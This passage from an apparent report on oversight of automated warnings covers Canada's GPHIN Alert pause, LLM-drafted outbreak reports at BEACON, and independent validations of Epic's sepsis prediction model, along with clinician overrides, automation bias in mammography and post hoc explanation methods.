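Subscribers were in a worse position than the panel. People who receive a false alarm can complain about it, but an official in another country who receives no Alert for months cannot tell a quiet period from a decision in Ottawa to stop sending them. The agency could have told subscribers about the pause in one email, and they could then have relied more on other services.

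A usable record of each proposed Alert could have been short, listing only the article, the time, the analyst's reason for proposing the Alert, the decision, who made it and why. WHO had recommended since 2014 that the reasons for discarding signals be logged. The panel could have answered most of its questions about the change to the approval rules from a dated, one-paragraph memo with a name on it.

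The panel's account of the agency suggests how such a change could go unrecorded. Managers came and went quickly, and fewer staff had public health credentials than before. The post of Chief Health Surveillance Officer, who was supposed to review the surveillance systems regularly, had been empty since 2017. Some of the senior managers directly above GPHIN could not say what Alerts were for or who received them. Gaube and colleagues argue that effective intervention takes both understanding and control, and these managers had only the control.

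### The signal from Wuhan inside the agency

At 10:30 p.m. Eastern time on Monday, 30 December 2019, the GPHIN analyst on duty until midnight noticed a *South China Morning Post* article about pneumonia in Wuhan. The article went into the Daily Report the next morning, ten hours later, along with one from the news agency AFP.

GPHIN does not publish a Daily Report on public holidays, so on 1 January the analysts produced a Special Report on the outbreak. GPHIN's management forwarded it shortly after 9 a.m., and both the agency's president and the Chief Public Health Officer, Theresa Tam, acted on it that day. The president informed the health minister's office and the departments responsible for foreign affairs and public safety. On 2 January Tam notified the chief medical officers of the provinces and territories, and the agency told the country's public health laboratories. On 3 January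 the agency asked WHO for more information. Canada confirmed its first case on 25 January.

Inside Canada, the warning reached the top of the agency within a day and a half, over a holiday, without an Alert. GPHIN sent nothing directly to its roughly 500 subscribers abroad. They could have searched the database, but the panel noted that subscribers generally need a question in mind to use it well, and few people were searching for pneumonia in Wuhan before they had heard about it.

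The panel's findings don't support blaming the missing Alert for the world's slow start. The panel saw no evidence that GPHIN could have detected the outbreak earlier. After the first reports, the analysts searched the previous months of data for anything they had missed and found nothing. They were checking their own work, which is a reason for some caution. Still, other services noticed the outbreak within about half a day of GPHIN, and it would be odd if all of them had overlooked the same earlier article.

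GPHIN could therefore have sent an Alert no earlier than the night of 30 December. ProMED, which had nearly 80,000 subscribers, published its report that same night. Foreign officials who read ProMED were hardly delayed by the lack of an Alert, but those who relied on GPHIN alone probably heard some hours or a few days late, depending on when the news reached them by another route.

The Auditor General of Canada found a more serious weakness at a later stage, when the agency's first risk assessments of the new virus did not consider the risk of a pandemic or its potential impact. GPHIN's analysts pass on what they find, and other teams in the agency judge how dangerous it is. Those teams had the news on 1 January 2020, and a faster email would not have improved their judgement of it.

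The effect of the pause is harder to estimate for the rest of 2019. If that year would otherwise have had between 21 and 90 Alerts, subscribers missed at least 20. Most of these would probably have been about outbreaks that faded by themselves, but nobody can check, because the panel's three examples are the only list of withheld Alerts.

### The managers' reasons and the new procedures

Senior managers told the panel they were uneasy about Alerts for two main reasons. They thought some Alerts had been premature or unnecessary, and they worried that foreign readers would take an Alert as the Canadian government's official position on an event in another country.

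The second worry is a serious one because GPHIN, unlike ProMED or BlueDot, is run by a state, and a government that fears for its trade and tourism may resent an email from Ottawa about a rumour of plague in one of its cities. The word "Alert" makes this worse for readers who know WHO's stricter definition. The panel called the concerns valid but did not think confusion about a product was a good enough reason to change Canada's approach to international surveillance.

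Managers could also have simply renamed the emails "signals" or added a line saying that the Canadian government had not confirmed the report. Either change would have dealt with the misunderstanding while leaving the warning in place. The panel recommended that the agency review its terminology with its partners and that Alerts remain a core part of GPHIN's work.

The Public Health Agency of Canada had written procedures for Alerts by the time the panel reported. The agency's final report dates them to October 2020, while the interim report gives September. The analysts on shift first discuss the article with the senior epidemiologist. They consider the criteria from the International Health Regulations, the credibility of the source and the number of people affected. They then give a brief justification to the Director of the Office of Situational Awareness, who decides whether to approve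 the Alert.

This is an improvement, because everyone now knows whose decision it is. But the justification is verbal. The procedure, as the panel described it, does not require anyone to write down the director's refusal or the reason for it, so a reviewer could have trouble finding out which warnings the director held back. The panel also suggested that the agency consider letting GPHIN's own manager approve Alerts. That would put the decision closer to people who know the material, and it would matter most at night, when each extra level of approval means waking another person.

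The panel found a second gap, in how GPHIN corrected false Alerts. After sending an Alert, the analysts look for articles that confirm or refute it until the matter is resolved. If an Alert turns out to be false, the news would probably appear in the Daily Report, which Canadian officials read. International subscribers do not get the Daily Report, and GPHIN sent them no correction, so they had to log into the platform or find out elsewhere.

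Foreign governments were thus receiving warnings without the retractions. Some would waste effort on an outbreak that did not exist. They would also have no good way of judging how often GPHIN was right, which they would need to know to decide how quickly to react to the next Alert. Sending corrections to the same recipients would ease the managers' worry about premature warnings too, since a premature Alert does much less damage if a correction follows. The panel asked the agency to consider sending the Daily Report or something like it abroad.

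### WHO's shared platform

Governments have often had more power to hold back a warning than any manager at GPHIN. Until 2007 WHO could act only on official information, so a country could delay an international response by not reporting an outbreak. GPHIN's monitoring of SARS in 2003 contributed to a revision of the International Health Regulations, which now allow WHO to question a government about a possible outbreak based on unofficial reports, including news articles.

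WHO's platform for collecting such reports, EIOS, draws on many sources, so WHO is less likely to miss an outbreak when one of them fails to report it. At the time of the review, about 20% of EIOS's input came from GPHIN. When GPHIN sent no Alert about Wuhan, WHO still had ProMED's post.

But because these services repeat one another's reports, several entries about an outbreak may all come from one newspaper article. If the article is wrong, a correction has to reach every service that repeated it. An official who sees four entries and one retraction may well conclude that three sources still support the story.

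Staff at WHO decide which signals to pursue and when to tell others. They do so mainly through the Event Information Site, a secure portal for governments, and Disease Outbreak News, which is public. WHO posted its first notice about Wuhan on the Event Information Site on 5 January 2020. Readers of Disease Outbreak News can see the events that WHO chose to publish and compare later reports with earlier ones, but they cannot see which signals the staff examined and dropped or which warnings WHO held back, just as they cannot see the Alerts that GPHIN did not send.

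### BEACON's public reports

In April 2025 Boston University launched the Biothreats Emergence, Analysis and Communications Network (BEACON), a service whose published warnings anyone can read. It draws on HealthMap's web searches and on observations that people send in. A large language model screens this material and writes a draft. According to Boston University's *BU Launches an Open-Source Infectious Diseases Monitoring Tool*, the model rates how serious the threat may be and how good the source is. An expert then decides whether to publish the draft, edit it or ask for another review.

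BEACON automates more of the process than GPHIN does. GPHIN's analysts send readers a link to the original news article, while BEACON's analysts start from a draft written by a model and have to notice if it has turned 40 suspected cases into 40 confirmed ones. Automation bias is a risk because a fluent draft with a risk score at the top looks finished. In a review of its first year, BEACON (2026) states that its analysts verify every signal by searching online and sometimes by talking to people in the region. According to the university's announcement, the whole process from detection to report takes minutes. Both can be true of a simple case with a good official source, but a few minutes is hardly enough to reach someone who knows about a rumour from a remote district.

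In its first year BEACON published about 2,170 reports, or six a day, close to the number of articles in GPHIN's Daily Report on a normal day. Nearly half began with a tip from an analyst, a partner or a member of the public, so the AI did not find all of them. BEACON has more than 34,000 active users, including governments, doctors and journalists, according to *Measles, Cholera, and Mpox* (2026) in The Brink, the university's research magazine. Since November 2025 BEACON's reports have also gone into EIOS.

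The expert who reviews a draft report can stop it without the public seeing. Once a report is out, anyone can compare it with what followed. A doctor in the affected town who spots a mistake can send in an observation, which goes through the same review. GPHIN's subscribers had no comparable public record to check an Alert against. Readers would benefit most if each correction were dated and stayed attached to the original report, so that they could count the errors as well as the successes.

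Kennedy (2026) announced in *Sharing open-source use of PandemIQ Llama LLM code* that BEACON's developers have also released their language model, PandemIQ Llama. Researchers can run it on articles they choose and measure how often it misreads them, which nobody outside BlueDot can do with BlueDot's engine. To learn which drafts BEACON's experts rejected, researchers would also need the rejected drafts, but publishing a false rumour of Ebola can do harm even if it is labelled "rejected". Opening an archive only to independent evaluators, or publishing a monthly count of rejections by reason, would avoid most of that harm.

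### Summaries written by AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Union's in-house research service, has tested language models on a related task. An official following an outbreak may have to piece together dozens of reports with different dates and case counts. *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (August 2026) reports exploratory research showing that AI can help combine this information faster than manual review. The Centre considers human oversight essential before anyone uses these tools in real surveillance.

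A month earlier, the Joint Research Centre's *The Digital Health Perspectives* had described some of the techniques. The Centre's researchers worked with material from EIOS, including ProMED's posts and WHO's Disease Outbreak News. They used several language models together to extract facts, which they found more reliable than using one. To write the story of an outbreak, their software first retrieved relevant reports and then composed a text from them. The researchers also listed the models' weaknesses, including a tendency to "hallucinate", or state things that are not in the sources.

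Using several models helps most when they make different mistakes. If one misreads a date and the others do not, the disagreement exposes the error. It helps much less when the source is ambiguous in a way that misleads all of them, and it cannot help when the source is wrong. Retrieval is more useful to a human checker, provided that the summary links each figure to the report it came from, so an official can open the report and check. Without the links, the official would have to read all the reports to check the summary, which would no longer save time.

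A model's summary can also hold back a warning without anyone deciding to. If the model leaves out one line about sick nurses, an official who reads only the summary won't know there was anything to override. The line is lost much like the articles that BlueDot's classifier discarded, except that the official believes they have read about the outbreak. A sensible test of such a tool would count omissions as well as false statements, and weight each error by how much it would have changed the assessment.

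The Centre's tools are prototypes that others could develop for operational use. An agency that adopts one will have to decide who may correct a summary and whether to tell readers about the correction, though some agencies may start using the tools before deciding. Two American physicians, Terry Adirim and Amy Molten, argue in a commentary covered by CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems* that AI is entering public health practice haphazardly and without adequate vetting.

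Nine countries will pilot Epi+, a new multilingual platform for event-based surveillance in Europe, in 2027, according to *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026) from the EU's disease control centre, ECDC. In November, ECDC and Italy's national health institute trained 40 epidemiologists and technical experts in Rome to prepare for it. The pilot countries can still decide, before the first warning comes in, who may hold one back and where that person must record the reason.

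## Sepsis alarms in hospitals

A hospital ward may have only an hour or two to verify a sepsis warning, while a public health agency can spend a day on a report of an outbreak. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news item from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI).

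Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and delay is dangerous. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) studied 49,331 patients in New York State. The odds of death rose by about 4% for each hour staff took to complete the first tests and give antibiotics, though some of that increase may reflect patients whose sepsis was harder to spot.

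Sepsis is difficult to recognise because fever, a fast pulse and confusion have many other causes, and no single test confirms the diagnosis. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, cite a study in which chart reviewers agreed on when sepsis began in only 36% of cases. A claim that software gives six hours' warning therefore depends heavily on whose starting time it uses. Treating everyone who might have sepsis isn't a good solution either. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, warn that doctors already order too many tests for infection, which probably leads to overdiagnosis and unnecessary antibiotics.

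### From a patient's record to an alarm

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The company developed it on pooled data from three health care organisations. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that weights items in a patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and orders for medicines, then adds them up and converts the total into a risk of sepsis.

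The software recalculates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. If the score reaches a threshold, an alarm prompts a nurse or doctor to consider sepsis. The software orders nothing itself, so it is at A1 on Liu and Liu's scale. Each hospital chooses its own threshold. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8 for the first version. The University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

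By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the company's sepsis model. Their evidence that it worked came mostly from Epic's own documents and from results that hospitals had reported jointly with the company.

### The Michigan test

In June 2021 Karandeep Singh and his colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or about 7%.

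The Michigan researchers first measured discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic's documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

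At the hospital's threshold, the model set off alarms for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the positive predictive value as 12%, meaning that 12% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The alarm could have added something to ordinary care for only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (7%), who set off an alarm and had not received antibiotics in time.

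Singh traced the gap between the two sets of results to how Epic had defined sepsis. The company counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such data learns partly to predict what doctors are about to do. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise and set off an alarm because a doctor already suspected an infection.

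Kamran and colleagues measured how much late predictions affected the model's score, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the predictions that came too late to help.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
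| Only those before staff ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranks patients slightly worse than chance. That row matters most to a nurse, because in 85% of the sepsis cases staff had begun tests or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Part of the drop may be unavoidable, since a record contains less information early in a hospital stay. Still, a buyer who saw only the first row would have expected much better performance.

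Other hospitals also had disappointing results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two Houston emergency departments. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65, with results that varied greatly between hospitals. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, which are the hospitals that most need help with sepsis.

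### Epic's reply and the choice of threshold

Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said Michigan's threshold was low, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and recommended a higher one for ordinary doctors and nurses. The company also cited a study of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

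In Michigan, about 66 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis. At the threshold used there, the alarm had a sensitivity of 33%, so it caught 22 of these and missed 44. Its specificity was 83%, so it also went off for 17% of the other 934, or 159. The positive predictive value was 22 ÷ 181, or 12%, and staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

The next table shows how steep the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms can be. Its middle row uses results from Tufts Medicine, a hospital network near Boston that tested Epic's newer version at a threshold of 25. The other two rows are invented examples of how changing the threshold might plausibly affect the results. Each row assumes 1,000 hospitalisations, 33 of them with sepsis.

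| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 80% | 70% | 26 | 7 | 290 | 8% |
| 25 | 62% | 87.6% | 20 | 13 | 120 | 14.5% |
| Higher | 40% | 96% | 13 | 20 | 39 | 25% |

Lowering the threshold from the highest setting to the middle one catches seven more patients but adds more than 11 false alarms for each. Lowering it one more step catches another six and adds more than 28 false alarms for each. No formula can determine the right threshold, because the choice depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many patients the staff can assess properly.

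Epic's own figures have the same pattern. The company reported a positive predictive value of 16% at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40, according to CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk*. A five-hospital study covered by EHRIntelligence found that thresholds of 8 to 10 made the first version more specific, but it then missed more cases and gave later warnings than simple bedside scores did.

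Raising the threshold, as Epic advised, would therefore have reduced false alarms at Michigan but increased the share of missed cases, which was already two thirds. Adjusting the threshold can find the model's best compromise between false alarms and missed cases, but it can't improve how the model ranks patients, and with an AUROC of 0.63 even the best compromise is poor.

The company also rejected the charge of secrecy. It said that hospital administrators could see the complete formula on their own systems, and that customers could read about the model's accuracy and training on a company website. Patients had no such access, and independent researchers needed a hospital's cooperation to test the model. American regulators later wrote disclosure rules for hospital software. But even with the formula, customers could learn how accurate the model was on their own wards only by comparing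 its scores with what happened to patients.

Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. That is generous, because hospitals buy an alarm to alert staff to sepsis they haven't noticed, and Epic's definition left those patients out.

### The second version

Epic began developing a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in August 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes documents showing that Epic also made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and began to recommend training it on each hospital's own data before use. These changes address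 the main criticisms from Michigan.

The new model combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, including Michigan. All four had adapted it to their own patients. The old model ran silently at the same time, which let the researchers compare the two models on the same people.

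The new version was better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, roughly double the old model's 7% to 14%. Among the cases it caught, the median alarm came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before staff first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a blood test for lactate, a marker of poor circulation.

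But the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's setting could get a flood of alarms or hardly any. The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores in the first hour if a blood count isn't yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share caught there:

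0.60 × (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.42

Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only if someone has ordered a culture and antibiotics. If the software and the staff both miss a patient's sepsis and the patient dies without treatment for it, the study does not count this as a case the software missed. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which affects most large studies of sepsis alarms.

The results also depend on whether researchers judge a model once per patient or hour by hour. Most such studies judge it once per patient, including Currey and Tarabichi (2025), which reported an AUROC of 0.90 for the new model in 35,076 emergency department visits. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used the same method for 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts and found an AUROC of 0.86. When they assessed the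 predictions hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%. The number of false alarms for each true one rose from six to 24.

The first method makes the model look better than it would at the bedside because it relies on knowing when sepsis began. For a patient who develops sepsis, it takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms, whereas a nurse has to respond to each alarm as it comes. Tufts used the standard version of the model, without local training, so other hospitals may do better. Still, the difference between the two methods is a reason not to compare figures from different studies.

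Many hospitals mute a patient's alarms for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. They suggest that an early false alarm mutes a later, correctly timed one. A hospital that wants to mute alarms might still allow one when the score rises sharply, and it should test its muting rule on old records before trying it on patients.

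According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

### Alarms that clinicians confirm or dismiss

Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which prompts a clinician to review the patient after each alarm and either confirm that sepsis is likely or dismiss the warning. The system records this judgement with the alert.

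*Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) followed the system's use at five hospitals for two years. TREWS flagged 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of all alarms, so they had clearly not come to ignore them. They confirmed 38% of the alarms they evaluated.

In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022), the same group examined deaths among patients with sepsis. Of the 590,736 patients the system monitored, the analysis focused on 6,877 who had sepsis and were flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alarm within three hours. After adjustment for severity and other differences, their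 mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of about 19%.

This association is encouraging, but the study did not randomly assign patients to quick or slow confirmation. Clinicians probably confirm obvious infections sooner, and those may also be easier to treat. A ward with too few nurses may respond late to alarms and delay other care too. Statistical adjustment can account for recorded differences, such as blood pressure, but not for how unusual a patient looked or how busy the ward was that night. Because every patient in the comparison had an alarm, the study is better evidence about the value of responding quickly than about what would have happened in a hospital without TREWS.

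Randomisation deals with these problems because the groups being compared differ at the outset only by chance. Physicians at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of Epic's first model with 598 patients in their emergency department (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). For one group of flagged patients, staff saw a warning and a pharmacist received a notification, while the other group had standard care. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it. According to MetroHealth, the group with the warning also had more days alive and out of hospital.

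So a model that performed badly at Michigan helped patients in Cleveland. The trial was small and took place in one department, and staff knew which patients had a warning. The result is still plausible, because most emergency patients have only just arrived and their doctors have had less time to notice sepsis unaided. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the score, because a second person knew that a patient might need antibiotics. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in Sepsis Watch, another alarm, where a nurse from the rapid response team reviews the warnings first. Hospitals that used Sepsis Watch gave antibiotics sooner, though that evidence does not come from a randomised trial.

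### What an override rate can mean

Hospitals often check whether an alarm works by looking at how many alerts staff override, a figure that is hard to interpret even though it is easy to collect. If 12% of flagged patients have sepsis, as at Michigan, a nurse with perfect judgement would override 88% of the alarms. If she overrode fewer, she would be treating patients who didn't have sepsis.

Better data on overrides exist for prescription warnings than for sepsis alarms. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, studied 157,483 warnings, of which clinicians overrode 53%. Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of recommendations based on a patient's kidney function. The two kinds of warning differed in usefulness despite these similar rates. The researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate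 but only 12% of the kidney-function overrides, which means that clinicians were usually rejecting good advice about kidney function.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. If acceptance depends on the number of reminders, something besides the merits of the advice is influencing the decision.

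A clinician may also have good reason to override an alarm because they have information that the software lacks. Sokol and colleagues give the example of two patients, one recovering and one getting worse, whose measurements match at a particular moment. A model that uses only the measurements from that moment gives both patients the same score. A nurse who has watched them all day knows which one to worry about, and is right to override the alarm for the one who is recovering.

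To tell bad alarms, tired staff and good judgement apart, a hospital needs to record more than a click on "dismiss". For each alarm, the audit log should contain:

- the score, the threshold, the model version and the measurements that went into the score
- when the alarm appeared, who saw it, and how many others that person had received on the shift
- when the person responded, what they did and, in a few words, why
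- whether the patient turned out to have sepsis.

If few flagged patients have sepsis and staff dismiss mainly the false alarms, the alarm is poor and staff are compensating for it. If staff dismiss more true cases late in a shift or after many alarms, fatigue is the more likely reason for those dismissals. When staff judge well, sepsis is much more common among patients whose alarms they confirm than among those whose alarms they dismiss.

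When a nurse dismisses an alarm and nobody orders a culture, the patient can't meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so the dismissal will look correct whatever happens next. A doctor who doesn't know the score or the nurse's response should therefore review a sample of charts, including some from patients who never set off an alarm. Requiring staff to give a reason for each dismissal adds to the burden that causes fatigue, and hurried staff will choose the first option. A hospital could ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases and still learn a good deal. Experiments that give clinicians deliberately wrong advice can test their judgement more directly.

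### Monitoring after launch

Testing before launch can't detect later drift in a model's accuracy, which can happen because the patients change or because a hospital switches to a different laboratory test or starts recording temperatures in another way. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the news outlet STAT that found the predictive value of Epic's sepsis algorithm had dropped significantly over time.

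Many hospitals do not test predictive models even at the start. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 61% of the American hospitals that used such models had checked their accuracy on local data. There is less evidence on what happens after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians.

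Yesil's conclusion that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent" goes further than the finding allows. Researchers often write up a project soon after it starts and may not mention a monitoring committee that meets every three months. Twelve studies are also a small sample. Even so, if none of them described any monitoring, the researchers probably did not consider it essential to a deployment.

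One reason for the neglect may be that nobody knows whose job it is. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the Epic Sepsis Model as one of four cases of an "accountability vacuum", in which responsibility for monitoring and correcting a system is unclear or exists only on paper. The vendor knows the model but doesn't see what happens to each hospital's patients, and a hospital may employ nobody who can analyse its own records. *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, an Australian evidence brief from NSW Health, lists among possible remedies a registry of AI tools that would give each tool's version, the people responsible, the last review date and local test results. The brief cautions that many of its proposals are untested in real health systems, but a registry is cheap and would at least show which hospitals still run the 2018 model.

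*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, lists override rates, accuracy in different groups of patients and missing data as things to monitor. Accuracy figures for a live alarm are hard to interpret because the alarm affects the outcomes used to judge it. If a doctor responds to a false alarm by ordering cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason, the patient may then meet the definition of sepsis, and the alarm is counted as correct. Conversely, early treatment can prevent organ failure, so that a useful alarm is recorded as false. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model was introduced, which makes a large distortion of the first kind less likely at their four sites.

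Running a model silently avoids the problem, since staff can't react to scores they don't see. Tufts ran Epic's second version silently before showing its scores to clinicians. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but their hospitals depended on the alarms for patient care. A hospital that depends on its alarms will also need a fallback before it can switch off a model that has become inaccurate.

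## Whether clinicians catch wrong AI advice, and whether explanations help

A radiologist who doubts an AI suggestion about a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, often has little to check it against except the image the software has already analysed, whereas a nurse who doubts a sepsis alarm can check the patient. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how well radiologists notice wrong suggestions by giving 27 of them 50 mammograms to read with the help of what they believed was an AI system.

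The radiologists placed each mammogram in a category of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each time, the system showed a suggested category that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Readers | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
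|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even they chose the wrong category more than half the time. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that made the finding look more serious than it was. In a screening clinic, following such suggestions would mean calling healthy women back for tests.

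These figures are a poor guide to how often software misleads radiologists in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that nobody's health depended on the answers in the study. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers also did not test the radiologists without AI, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. If these readers would have rated 60% of the images correctly by themselves, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. The high error rate may also have made the readers more suspicious than they would be in a clinic, where a wrong suggestion might come once a day.

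Readers can also miss cancers when the software flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it is direct evidence for this form of automation bias.

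People also make these mistakes with advice they believe comes from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

Clinicians can also ignore good advice. Researchers in Copenhagen ran a randomised trial of software that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, reports that the software recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster. Yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cases than those without them. The alerts came with no explanation, and Hildt thinks this may have made the dispatchers hesitate, though frequent false alarms and poor training could also be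 the cause. A good explanation should make clinicians more willing to accept correct advice and less willing to accept wrong advice.

### How heatmaps and feature scores work

Some models, such as the formula behind Epic's first sepsis alarm, need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. A deep neural network, the kind of model that reads most medical images, may combine millions of numbers in ways that nobody can follow. Developers therefore add a second calculation that runs after the model gives its output and produces a "post hoc" explanation.

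For images, the explanation is usually a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the areas with the most influence on the output. One common method, Grad-CAM, starts from the network's score for a finding such as a fracture. A late layer of the network contains a set of coarse maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The method calculates how much the score would rise if each map became slightly stronger, and uses the average result as that map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps at every location and sets negative totals to zero:

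Heat at a location = max(0, sum of each map's weight × its value at that location)

Finally, the software enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

When a model makes a prediction from a patient's record, the usual explanation is a list of scores showing how much each item contributed. A method called SHAP calculates the scores by adding the items in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose a model puts the average patient's risk of deteriorating at 10%. For one patient, its estimate is 20% given only fast breathing, 30% given only low blood pressure, and 50% given both. Fast breathing adds 10 points when it comes first and 20 when it comes second, so its score is 15. Low blood pressure adds 20 or 30, so its score is 25. Together the scores make up the 40-point difference between this patient's risk and the average.

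LIME, another method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, for instance by hiding patches of an image. It records the model's output for each copy and fits a simple formula that approximates the model's output for cases close to the original.

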